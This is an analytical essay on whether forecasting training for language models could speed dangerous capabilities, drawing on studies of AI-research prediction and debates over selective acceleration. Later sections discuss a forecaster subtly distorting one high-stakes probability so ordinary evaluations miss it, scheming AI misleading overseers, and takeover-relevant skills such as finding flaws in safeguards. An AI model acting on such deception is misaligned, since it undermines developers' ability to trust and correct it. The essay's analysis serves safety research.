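In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare research ideas before anyone tests them. Lee and colleagues cite this experiment as a success for forecasting. The model reads summaries of two competing ideas, without results, and predicts which will do better on most of a set of benchmarks. The pairs came from AI conference papers, and an example is two methods for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. In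 each published test pair, at least one idea appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff.

| Test | Pairs | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | 1,585 | 77.0% | GPT-4.1 before training, 51.9% |
| Published ideas about language processing | 45 | 64.4% | majority vote of five experts, 48.9% |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | coin flip, 50% |

The first result is the most reliable because its test was so large. However, a prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the same winner when the two ideas swapped places. A model that guesses independently each time scores 25% under this rule, and the untrained model scored higher. Some of the improvement from training may have come from the model no longer changing its answer when the order changed.

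The system beat the experts by seven pairs out of 45, or 15.5 percentage points. Chance alone typically shifts such a difference by about ten points, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair. On the unpublished ideas, 21 correct answers out of 33 could easily be luck.

Wen and colleagues describe their task as a type of forecasting, but they used ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train the model to reproduce the recorded winner. When they fine-tuned it on its own written reasoning that had led to right answers, accuracy was 48%, no better than before. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% when trained on the same 6,000 pairs. The skill therefore seems to depend on what the model already knows about AI research.

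### How predictions save experiments

Imagine a team with ten ideas for improving a model, exactly one of which works. Testing an idea takes 1,000 GPU-hours. If the team tests the ideas in random order, it finds the good one after 5.5 tests on average. Now suppose a model ranks the ideas first, and has probability a of placing the good idea above any particular bad one. On average, 9(1 − a) of the nine bad ideas will rank above the good one, so the team needs

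1 + 9(1 − a)

tests. The table includes the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' system and a lower figure from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, who had models predict which of two machine-learning solutions would score higher.

| Accuracy on pairs | Average tests needed | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5 | 5,500 |
| 61.5% (Zheng and colleagues) | 4.5 | 4,500 |
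| 77% (Wen and colleagues) | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 90% (hypothetical) | 1.9 | 1,900 |

With 77% accuracy, the team saves 44% of its computing. The whole project speeds up by less, because the team also has to think of ideas, write code and interpret results. If tests take half the project's time, the project finishes about 22% sooner.

The team also can't tell from a ranking whether all ten ideas are bad. For that, the team needs a well-calibrated probability for each idea. Forecasting training could help, since it has improved calibration most clearly.

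Predictions can also save computing after an experiment has begun. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. In a pilot on groups of similar runs, the researchers continued only the run in each group that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. This came very close to the best result available and took at least a third less training than continuing the runs that were leading at that point. But no model could reliably identify runs that would later fail, which limits how much computing a team could save by stopping bad runs early.

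*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a choice much like the one among ten ideas. Claude Opus 5 picked three of 16 proposed changes to a language model or to the software that runs it. The researchers had already tested all the changes, so they could calculate how much improvement Claude lost by missing the best one. The table shows this loss as a percentage of the loss from picking three at random.

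| Area of research | Without past results | With past results in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | 21% | 5% |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 29% | 4% |
| Teaching a model mathematics from another model's answers | 55% | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 53% | 20% |
| Making a model run faster | 84% | 59% |

Claude chose much better than chance in four of the five areas, even without past results. With past results it did better in all five, although a simple statistical method that looked up similar experiments beat it in one area, making a model run faster.

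### Using predictions to train a researcher

A developer could also use predicted results to train a model to propose better experiments. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.8-27B in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They estimated that a typical training run would need results for 25,600 proposals, and that getting real results would cost over $16 million even if each proposal changed only a small language model.

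They therefore had GPT-6-sol predict the results. Qwen read about a small language model and earlier attempts to improve it, then wrote eight proposals. GPT-6-sol read records of real experiments and predicted how much each proposal would help. Reinforcement learning made Qwen more likely to write the proposals that GPT-6-sol predicted would help most. Three times during training, the researchers ran some of the proposals that GPT-6-sol rated highest and added the real results to its records. They ran only 200 experiments, including the 100 they started with.

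The researchers then tested Qwen's proposals by carrying them out. The table shows the results for ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. The gain is how much better the small model predicts text, measured in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Model writing the proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made the small model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70% |
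| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 past results in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 past results in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 39% |

After training, Qwen proposed better changes on average than the much stronger model that had predicted its results. Producing the training data cost about $40,000, including the real experiments.

The method worked only while GPT-6-sol's predictions were reasonably accurate. In a comparison run, the researchers never added new results to GPT-6-sol's records, and its accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, which is below chance. It had overrated one harmful change to the training algorithm, and Qwen learned to propose that change in 79% of its attempts on one family of models. This is another example of the optimizer's curse, since training favours whatever the predictor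 overrates. In the main run, real results showed that the change was harmful, and the share fell to 8%.

This is the clearest case so far of prediction improving a dangerous capability. But it involved single changes to small models, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether Qwen could run a whole research project. They also did not train GPT-6-sol to forecast. Better predictions would probably have led to better proposals, but nobody has trained the predictor and measured the effect.

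### Would training on news help with AI research?

All of these predictors relied on knowledge of AI experiments. A model that practises forecasting elections and court cases learns little about training algorithms, so any improvement at predicting AI experiments would have to come from a more general skill.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that general skill matters less than relevant evidence. Without past results, having Claude reason as long as possible raised the correlation between its ranking of the changes and the true ranking only from 0.61 to 0.65. With past results and only brief reasoning, the correlation was 0.89. Among the 13 models they compared, the worst one with past results ranked the changes slightly better than the best one without them.

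Experience also transferred only partly between similar projects. Past results from the same project raised the correlation by an average of 0.27, while results from other language-model projects raised it by an average of 0.10. This comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of projects. Still, if experience with one language-model project helps only this much with another, experience with elections probably helps much less with either.

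*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained directly on research outcomes match or beat frontier models at predicting which idea will succeed. It proposes using these models to reward AI research agents, but does not show that they help in a real project. Wang and colleagues warn that better predictions of experiments could speed up work on AI capabilities as well as on safety. Whether forecasting training contributes to AI research therefore depends largely on whether the training questions include AI experiments.

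### Long-range strategic planning

Good predictions should be especially valuable in strategy, because a government or company can't rerun a crisis to see what another decision would have done. But strategy is also the area where forecasting training provides the least practice, because its questions seldom look years ahead or cover the effects of decisions that nobody made.

Some lists of AI risks include forecasting. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, names "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the capabilities that could create systemic risk. Companies that sign the code agree to consider these capabilities when they look for risks. The list doesn't specify a test or a dangerous level of skill. "Long-horizon" may also apply to forecasting as well as planning, in which case predicting next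 month's news would probably not count.

Company policies concentrate on other abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattack, autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running) and automated AI research. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* comes closest to covering strategic planning. It lists "long-range autonomy" as a research category, meaning that it could pose severe risks but doesn't yet meet the company's criteria for regular tracking.

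One project does use forecasting scores to measure a dangerous capability. TakeOverBench, a website introduced in PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, tracks progress on nine dangerous capabilities listed in a 2023 paper. For long-horizon planning, its *Benchmarks* page uses METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. For political strategy, the ability to gain and use political influence, the site uses ForecastBench. Its *Political strategy* page argues that forecasting is a fundamental part of strategic planning, but acknowledges that ForecastBench doesn't measure political strategy directly.

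On that page, OpenAI's o3 scores 8% when it forecasts on its own and 20% when its prompt includes the crowd's forecast. Seeing that forecast doesn't make the model more than twice as good at politics, so the score is a poor measure of political skill. A better test would measure whether forecasting training improves a model's results when it pursues a political goal against capable opponents.

### Persuasion and cyberattack

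Predicting how someone will react makes it easier to persuade them. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* in which Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues found that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. Training a model on such results could help a campaign choose among ten messages, just as it helps researchers choose among ten ideas.

The savings would usually be smaller, though, because testing a message is quick. A chatbot gets each reply within seconds, and an advertiser can try ten versions on small groups in a day. Ordinary event forecasts would help even less, since knowing whether a bill will pass doesn't show what would change a particular voter's mind. They might help a campaign decide when to act or which issue to focus on. A model with a public record of accurate forecasts might also win people's trust, which a dishonest user could exploit.

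Existing tests of persuasion don't depend on predicting events. TakeOverBench uses MakeMeSay, a game in which a model tries to get its conversation partner to say a secret word. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation in its tests of abilities that people could misuse. Giving such tests to a model before and after forecasting training would show whether it had become more persuasive.

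The link between event forecasting and cyberattack capability looks weak. *CyberDualEval* (2026) measures the risk of a model's answer by how much more work someone would need to turn that answer into a harmful capability. That work is mostly technical, and news about past attacks contains few of the necessary details. Attackers can also often test their methods privately and see at once whether they work, so they have little need to estimate their chance of success.

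Prediction matters more when a failed attempt would alert the defenders. An attacker then has to predict how an organisation will respond, which is closer to predicting the human decisions that forecasting questions cover. But organisations rarely publish how they respond to attempted attacks, so there is little data to train on. Better calibration could also help a model recognise when one of its technical judgments is unreliable, but this would help a defender too.

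### Biological weapons

Experiments in biology, as in AI research, are slow and expensive. A model that could predict their results might replace some of a skilled scientist's experience. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons, and judges that the model can't replace it. But Anthropic thinks the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

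News questions seem unlikely to weaken this constraint. Forecasting whether an outbreak will spread to another country teaches a model about reporting, travel and past epidemics, but nothing about how to make a pathogen. Training on laboratory results would be more worrying, but there is little evidence yet of how well it would work. Wen and colleagues discuss a study in which models predicted neuroscience results by distinguishing a paper's real abstract from a copy with altered findings. They consider this much easier than predicting the result of a new experiment, because even a small fine-tuned model was right more than 80% of the time.

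Companies mostly test whether models have biological knowledge and can give practical help. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic's tests for advanced biological research included creative biology and short computational tasks. Testing whether a model can predict experimental results would measure the relevant skill more directly.

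### No direct tests so far

No published study seems to have given dangerous-capability tests to a model before and after forecasting training. The results of existing tests would also be hard to combine into an overall answer. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such evaluations, notes that most cover a single capability, belong to one company or report results that can't be merged into one profile.

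If forecasting training improved a model's research judgment, such as its choice of experiments, short programming tasks might not reveal the improvement. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview's AI-research ability through tasks, a survey of Anthropic staff and comparisons with the company's own researchers.

Wen and colleagues' idea pairs would make a good first test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on news questions and another on questions about older events that it can answer from memory, then ask both to predict which research ideas worked. If only one copy was right on 30% of the 1,585 pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be √(0.30/1,585), or about 1.4 percentage points, so researchers could detect a gain of three points.

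For a current model, the researchers would need new pairs from papers published after its knowledge cutoff. They would also need a fairly strong model, because an 8-billion-parameter forecaster might fail most tests of cyberattack or AI research skills both before and after training. Its unchanged scores would then be weak evidence of what the same training would do for a leading model.

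## Is forecasting a safer capability to advance than others?

Forecasting looks safer to advance than AI research or biology, because a better forecast doesn't directly give anyone a new technology. But training a model to forecast uses the same fast, automatic rewards as training it to code, and the best AI forecasters now search the web and run programs much as other AI agents do. Both similarities make forecasting less distinct from riskier capabilities.

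### Understanding and building

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, Finnveden distinguishes between using AI to understand the world and using it to build new technologies. He counts forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as understanding, and coding, AI research, biological research and robotics as building. He would like AI to be better at understanding by the time it reaches any given level of ability at building, because new technologies could cause accidents, especially an AI takeover, or reach people who would misuse them, especially as biological weapons. Better understanding could help prevent both. He suspects this view is right but isn't confident.

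The idea is useful only if developers can speed up understanding without speeding up building just as much. Finnveden gives four differences that might make this possible:

- Building usually has better feedback from experiments.
- Precise mathematical models are easier to make for building, and more helpful.
- Technology is more specialised, while understanding has to combine messy evidence from many fields.
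- Building is usually less political, so it depends less on correcting political bias.

He grants that all four have exceptions, but thinks they hold often enough to affect which methods work best.

An engineer can run a test and see the result at once, whereas an analyst who predicts a coup normally has to wait. Forecasting training removes much of this difference through backtesting, since a program can score a forecast about last year's coup within seconds. The training therefore succeeds by giving understanding the kind of feedback that was supposed to distinguish it from building. Some of the difference remains, because a single outcome is a noisy reward and there are few outcomes for forecasts of more than a year. So the training mainly improves the part of understanding that is already most like building, which is answering short questions with checkable answers, and does much less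 for philosophy or long-range strategy.

The training method could also transfer to other fields, even if forecasting skill doesn't. A developer who learns how to train a model on uncertain outcomes, for example by leaving out the division in GRPO, can use the same method to train a model on the results of drug trials or engineering tests.

The difference in mathematical models mostly holds for judgmental forecasting, with finance as the main exception. Astral Codex Ten guessed in summer 2026 that the best bots were very slightly better than the best people in finance and very slightly worse elsewhere.

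Forecasting relies on messy evidence from many fields, which may make it less safe to advance. A model that learns to weigh conflicting evidence on any subject might also get better at choosing AI experiments, whereas one that learns to design one type of chip gains little elsewhere. This breadth separates forecasting from engineering, and it is also the main reason to expect the second premise of the worry to hold.

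Political bias offers the best support for Finnveden's distinction. If a model overestimates one party's chances by ten percentage points in every race, this adds 0.01 to its average Brier score. Training on outcomes can correct the bias, and the correction would be almost useless to an engineer. No published study seems to have measured how much of the gain from forecasting training comes from such corrections.

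### Synthetic text and generated questions

Finnveden recommends generating forecasting questions but not working on synthetic pretraining text, even though such text could help train a capable model that knows nothing about the last century. He expects capabilities researchers to explore synthetic text well without help, because it would be so useful for AI capabilities in general. His stated reason is mainly that the work would be redundant, but someone worried about faster AI progress could also object that it would be harmful.

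Finnveden wanted projects that industry had little reason to pursue and that would benefit from growing computing power. Automatically generating forecasting questions met these criteria in August 2024, when few people were doing it at scale. The case is weaker now that several research groups have done it and startups are raising money to train forecasters. By the same criteria, another pipeline for generating questions about next month's news would add little.

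Better synthetic text could be harmful because pretraining shapes everything a model can do, so the text would probably improve most of the model's abilities. Generated forecasting questions would raise the same concern if a company trained a model on far more than the tens of thousands used so far and its general reasoning improved. Researchers have barely tested whether forecasting training improves other kinds of reasoning. Using the questions only to test models would not fully avoid the concern, because anyone can train on a published set of questions and answers.

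Developers can reduce the risk by choosing which questions to train on. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, note that training on a measure of one skill sometimes improves other skills, and that the best measures for speeding up a helpful application cause less of this spillover. They add that a project can be worthwhile even with some spillover. For forecasting, a developer could include questions about diplomacy and public health but leave out questions about which AI experiments will work.

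### Forethought's case for moving faster

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want people who work on existential risks, such as human extinction, to speed up AI applications that would help with those risks, and forecasting is one of their main examples. Good forecasts of new technologies and their strategic effects would give people time to prepare. A forecaster with a strong public record might also give rival governments a shared estimate of what to expect.

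The order in which capabilities arrive is central to Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's argument. Suppose one AI system can warn that an experiment is dangerous, and another can carry out the experiment. If the warning system arrives a month earlier, people can use it in time. During rapid progress, a small change in timing could matter a lot. They also note that delaying a harmful application often requires broad agreement, while anyone can start speeding up a helpful one. They suggest that perhaps 30% of people in the field of existential risk should focus on this kind of work.

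AI forecasts are faster and cheaper to get than human ones. For Astral Codex Ten, FutureSearch's system estimated the chance that a new project would halve the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. According to the Astral Codex Ten article, the alternative was to pay a team of human superforecasters tens of thousands of dollars for weeks of research.

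Even accurate forecasts can reduce risk only if people act on them. The article's author also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. The author belongs to a movement that had put its money and energy into such a treaty, and he did not give up hope, because he thought the question was too unlike the ones these systems had been tested on. That may be correct, but many of the questions that matter most for safety are unusual in the same way, so the people in charge would have good reason to doubt even an accurate forecast.

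Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* treats fast feedback as an advantage. When nobody can check an answer, training a model to give answers that people find helpful may teach it to be persuasive instead of truthful. Ordinary forecasts have less of this problem because events reveal the mistakes. This feedback makes forecasting both more like building and easier to trust. The exception is very long-range forecasts, which nobody can check for years.

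Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also discusses whether speeding up useful applications could speed up AI progress in general. It considers an automated negotiation tool peripheral to AI research. Such a tool might attract investment to AI or draw talented people away from other AI work, but its net effect on the pace of progress is probably very small. A tool that automates research in one field, however, could help automate research in others, and anyone deciding whether to build it should count this as a drawback.

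The appendices do not place forecasting in either group, and it could belong in both. Software that organises an existing model's searches is like the negotiation tool, since it does not change the model. Training a model to forecast is closer to the research tool if it improves the model's general judgment. This complicates another piece of Forethought's advice, that good datasets stay useful longer than software designed for a particular model. Developers can reuse a dataset to train the next model, which keeps the dataset useful but would also spread any general gains.

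### The dispute over selective acceleration

Some AI safety researchers oppose the general approach of speeding up helpful skills. The debate has mostly been about philosophy, strategy and other skills an AI would need for safety research, but several of the arguments also apply to forecasting.

The critics argue that the same weaknesses in models hold back both safety research and AI research. Models have poor judgment about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer, so fixing these faults would speed up both. Short-range forecasting is a partial exception because people can check forecasts against events, but better judgment under uncertainty would still help an AI company decide what to try next.

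They also argue that faster progress leaves less time for work that AI can't speed up. Persuading a legislature to pass a law takes time even with excellent advice. Forecasts might convince some members that the law is needed, but the legislature would still have to hold hearings and votes.

A third objection is that techniques developed for one purpose get used for others. Asking a model to "think step by step" seemed like a harmless way to get more careful answers, but it helped lead to the reasoning models that AI companies now train. A method developed to improve forecasts about public policy could likewise improve other capabilities.

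Defenders of the strategy reply that training on one kind of task usually doesn't carry over very far, at least at smaller scales. AI companies also train their models directly on coding and AI research, so a small project that helps with these skills indirectly would change little. To limit the spread of techniques, defenders suggest preparing datasets and adapting existing methods instead of inventing new ones.

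Critics see a contradiction in supporters' claims that improving the helpful skills is easy because companies neglect them, but that affecting general progress is hard because companies have already made the easy improvements. One defender replies that a speaker of a rare language could make a model much better at that language without making it better at debating ethics or proving theorems. The second premise is about whether forecasting is like a rare language in this respect. Levy's large gains from a few thousand dollars of training suggest that companies had neglected forecasting, but they don't show that it is separate from other skills.

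The defenders are more worried about skills that would help an AI take over and that companies are not already training, because an outside project could make a real difference to these. Their example is finding flaws in the safeguards that developers place around an AI. Another could be predicting how developers or governments would respond to an AI's actions. Ordinary news questions give a model only indirect practice at this, but a dataset about how organisations detect and respond to misbehaving AI systems would give much more direct practice.

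### Is a system that only gives probabilities safer?

Levy argues in *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* that improving question-answering is safer than building increasingly independent agents. He thinks a strongly superhuman forecaster could solve most of our problems just by answering questions with probabilities. It would work more slowly than a superintelligence that acted for itself, but he thinks it would be less likely to kill us. He expects its answers to be reliable because training always rewards the same simple thing, predicting what will happen. He adds in a note that the forecaster would have to be cut off from outside networks and only able to read until it gave its final answer.

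Limiting what a system can output makes it safer. A probability given as a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits of information. That is too little to encode a computer program or a persuasive essay. But institutions often want reasons as well as a number, and an explanation gives the model far more room to influence its reader.

The best recent forecasters also do much more than give a number. Levy's model relies on search tools and forecast better with live search than with his archive, so isolating it could make it less accurate. Besides reading pages, a model on the live web sends search queries to outside companies, and some pages let visitors submit forms or change accounts.

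A daily snapshot of the web might keep most of the accuracy. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar product, Epochal's Time Portal, which lets AI agents browse the web as it was at past dates, using an archive of more than a trillion pages. The company had agents forecast 347 live questions from prediction markets, then repeated the test in the archive weeks later. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that the archive gave the agents nearly the same evidence as the live web, though it doesn't show that the forecasts were good.

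Forecasting training can overlap with agent training. Time Portal, for example, comes with a Linux computer whose clock, software and downloads match the chosen date, so a model that practises forecasting there also practises browsing and using a computer.

A short program can turn even a pure forecaster into an agent. The program lists possible actions, gets the forecaster's estimate of how likely each is to succeed, and carries out the most promising one. This works well only if the forecaster can predict the effects of actions, a skill that models learn poorly from ordinary news questions. But if it can, restricting the format of its answers offers little protection, because the danger depends on who can query the forecaster and what they do with the answers.

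Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Suppose depositors trust a forecaster so much that its forecast decides whether a bank survives. If the forecaster announces a 10% chance of failure, they leave their money in the bank and the true chance is 10%. If it announces 99%, they withdraw their money and the true chance is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first and 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 for the second. A reward for accuracy alone would therefore favour the forecast that ruins the bank. Backtesting doesn't teach a model to influence events, because no forecast can change a past event, but training on public forecasts of live events could. *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers the problem distant, because it would become serious only if people trusted AI forecasters very much.

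### Knowledge that developers can't draw out

A forecaster may have knowledge that its developers can't get out of it. Finnveden's example of an AI that reveals only stock prices is an extreme case. He wants developers to be able to use as much of an AI's knowledge as the AI could use for its own goals. Otherwise, an AI trying to take over could surprise them with abilities they didn't know it had.

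Levy's simple reward would not reliably prevent this. Suppose a forecaster answers 999 questions honestly but shifts its probability on one important question 50 percentage points away from its honest estimate. This adds 0.25 to its expected Brier score on that question, but only 0.00025 to its average over all 1,000. No ordinary evaluation would detect such a small change. If the important question is about an event ten years away, the forecaster's developers also can't check the answer in time.

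Finnveden suggests testing for this kind of deception. One team would make AI forecasters as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers would check whether people advised by these forecasters noticed. If people accepted terrible forecasts, developers should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about events more than a month away, and probably about nearer events in rare, high-stakes situations.

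Forecasting training could make such hidden knowledge more or less of a problem. Finnveden leans towards less, because models already know a lot from pretraining and practice at forecasting would partly teach developers how to draw it out. The evidence that small training sets mostly bring out existing abilities supports his view. But he also expects models to learn wordless rules of thumb from short-range questions, and these would make their forecasts harder to check.

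The way developers build a forecaster also affects how safe it is. Forethought suggests in its appendices that reinforcement learning on a system's behaviour is more likely to give it subversive goals than methods that put no direct pressure on its planning. Forethought also prefers agents built from prompts and visible steps to agents trained end to end, because people can see more of how they work. By these standards, a forecaster that combines an existing model with good research software is safer than an equally accurate one that learned to plan its searches through reinforcement learning.

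### Who else is training forecasters

Companies now have strong reasons of their own to improve AI forecasting. The trading firm DRW invested in Mantic's first funding round, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reports that Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, wants to help businesses forecast geopolitical and market events. Guodong Zhang, one of Epochal's three founders, funds the company.

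| Company | Date of report | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Mantic | August 2025 | $4 million |
| Sooth Labs | April 2026 | about $50 million, still being raised |
| Epochal | November 2026 | $100 million |

Trading adds to the demand for AI forecasters. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. He did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and now had competitors. Prediction markets can therefore reward only a few successful forecasters, but the stock market is far larger.

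Much of this commercial work adds little to general AI models because it is on the software around them. FutureSearch also keeps the details of its system private. Epochal is more relevant to the worry because its product, which has a free limited version, makes it easier for other developers to train forecasters.

Academic projects are much cheaper but share more. At an assumed price of $3 per H100-hour, the project by Chandak and colleagues cost about $63,000, including the questions. Zhang's $100 million could pay for almost 1,600 projects like it. Chandak and colleagues also released their model, code and data. The questions will become less useful as knowledge cutoffs move later, but anyone can use the same method to make new ones from recent news. The method will therefore probably do more than the questions to spread forecasting training.

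### What safety-motivated work adds

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think outside efforts can bring forward the most obviously profitable AI applications by perhaps a few weeks or months, and less profitable ones by many months or even years. *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that investors are probably already interested in forecasting. So safety-motivated work probably brings forward short-range forecasting for businesses by no more than a few months. It could make a larger difference to forecasts that are hard to sell, such as public warnings about rare disasters.

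Safety-motivated researchers who work on forecasting do limited harm if they bring forward companies' adoption of forecasting training by only a short time. If this training makes general AI progress 1% faster once companies adopt it, and the researchers bring adoption forward by two months, general progress gains 1% of two months, or about 14 hours. If the training makes progress 20% faster, the gain is 12 days. These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the effect.

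However, the same reasoning limits the benefit. If companies would have adopted the training two months later anyway, the world gets better forecasts only two months sooner. Without commercial interest, the researchers might have brought the training forward by two years. At 1%, general progress would then gain about a week, but the world would have better forecasts two years sooner. Commercial interest therefore reduces both effects in the same proportion.

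Forethought's appendices recommend comparing the benefit of having an application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI progress were slower. In this example, that means comparing a month of better forecasts with delaying AI progress by 1% of a month, or about seven hours. Timing also matters, since a few weeks of good forecasts during a crisis could be worth more than a year of them beforehand.

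Safety-motivated researchers can improve the ratio by working on what companies neglect. Without needing a more capable model, they could use existing forecasting models to answer public questions, check whether the reasons the models give reflect how they reached their forecasts, and help governments judge when to trust those forecasts.

Keeping forecasting methods private would limit their use in training general models, but it creates another risk. *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that a group with the best tools for understanding the world could use them to gain money or political power, then use those gains to stay ahead. This could happen even if forecasting training never improved any other skill. Publishing the methods would make such an advantage harder to keep, but it would also make it easier for every AI company to add forecasting to its training.
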